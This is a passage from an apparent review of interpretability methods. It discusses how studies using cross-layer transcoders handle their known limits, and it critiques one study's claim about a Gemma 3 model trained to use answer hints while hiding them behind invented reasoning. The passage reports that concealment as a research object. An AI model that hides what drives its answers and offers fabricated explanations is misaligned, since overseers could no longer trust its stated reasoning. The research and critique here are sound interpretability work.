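A few later studies show how researchers handle the disclosed limits when they apply the methods, but they are too few to show what is typical. In *Believe it or Not*, a study on the ICML 2026 programme, Singhal and Kumar used reconstruction error in an unusual way. They trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, while inventing plausible reasoning for its answers.

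They then applied CLTs trained on the original model to the altered one. They inferred that training had added new computation where the CLTs reconstructed the activations badly, mostly in layers 20 to 23. They also found two features that were active on every test prompt in the altered model and never in the original, so they are candidates for part of the hidden mechanism.

This uses a disclosed weakness to detect change, and Singhal and Kumar tested how specific the method is. They report that the CLTs could not distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes in answer format. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change from training.

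That result undermines one of their other conclusions. The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, which they take as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But suppose that each pattern consists of a shared change from training and an unrelated part one tenth as large. The correlation would then be

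10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

even if the shared part had nothing to do with concealment. The high correlation is what we would expect if most of the difference came from the new format.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* likewise puts a disclosed weakness to work, by using error nodes as a clue to faulty reasoning.

Other applications depend on the shape of the graph. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Michael J. Kenney that searches Neuronpedia graphs for recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. CLTs tend to give shorter paths than PLTs for the same language model, so a recurring pattern might come from the transcoder rather than the model. Comparing the patterns in both kinds of graph would help determine which.

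Lange and colleagues write in the abstract of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the outputs of CLTs are "often treated as reliable descriptions" of what a model is doing. They give this as a reason for their study, but the abstract includes no count or example. The evidence from other groups is mixed. The joint report and the circuit-tracer paper state important limits, and Singhal and Kumar report a test that their method failed. But Singhal and Kumar also present a correlation as proof of concealment, and the circuit-tracer paper's warnings omit the risk that most concerned Lange and colleagues.

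Lange and colleagues' remark is therefore plausible as a warning, but it does not show how often researchers make the mistake. People seem more likely to mention limits they can see in a graph, such as error nodes and missing attention. A skipped step is not visible in the graph, and someone who makes only one graph has no particular reason to look for it.
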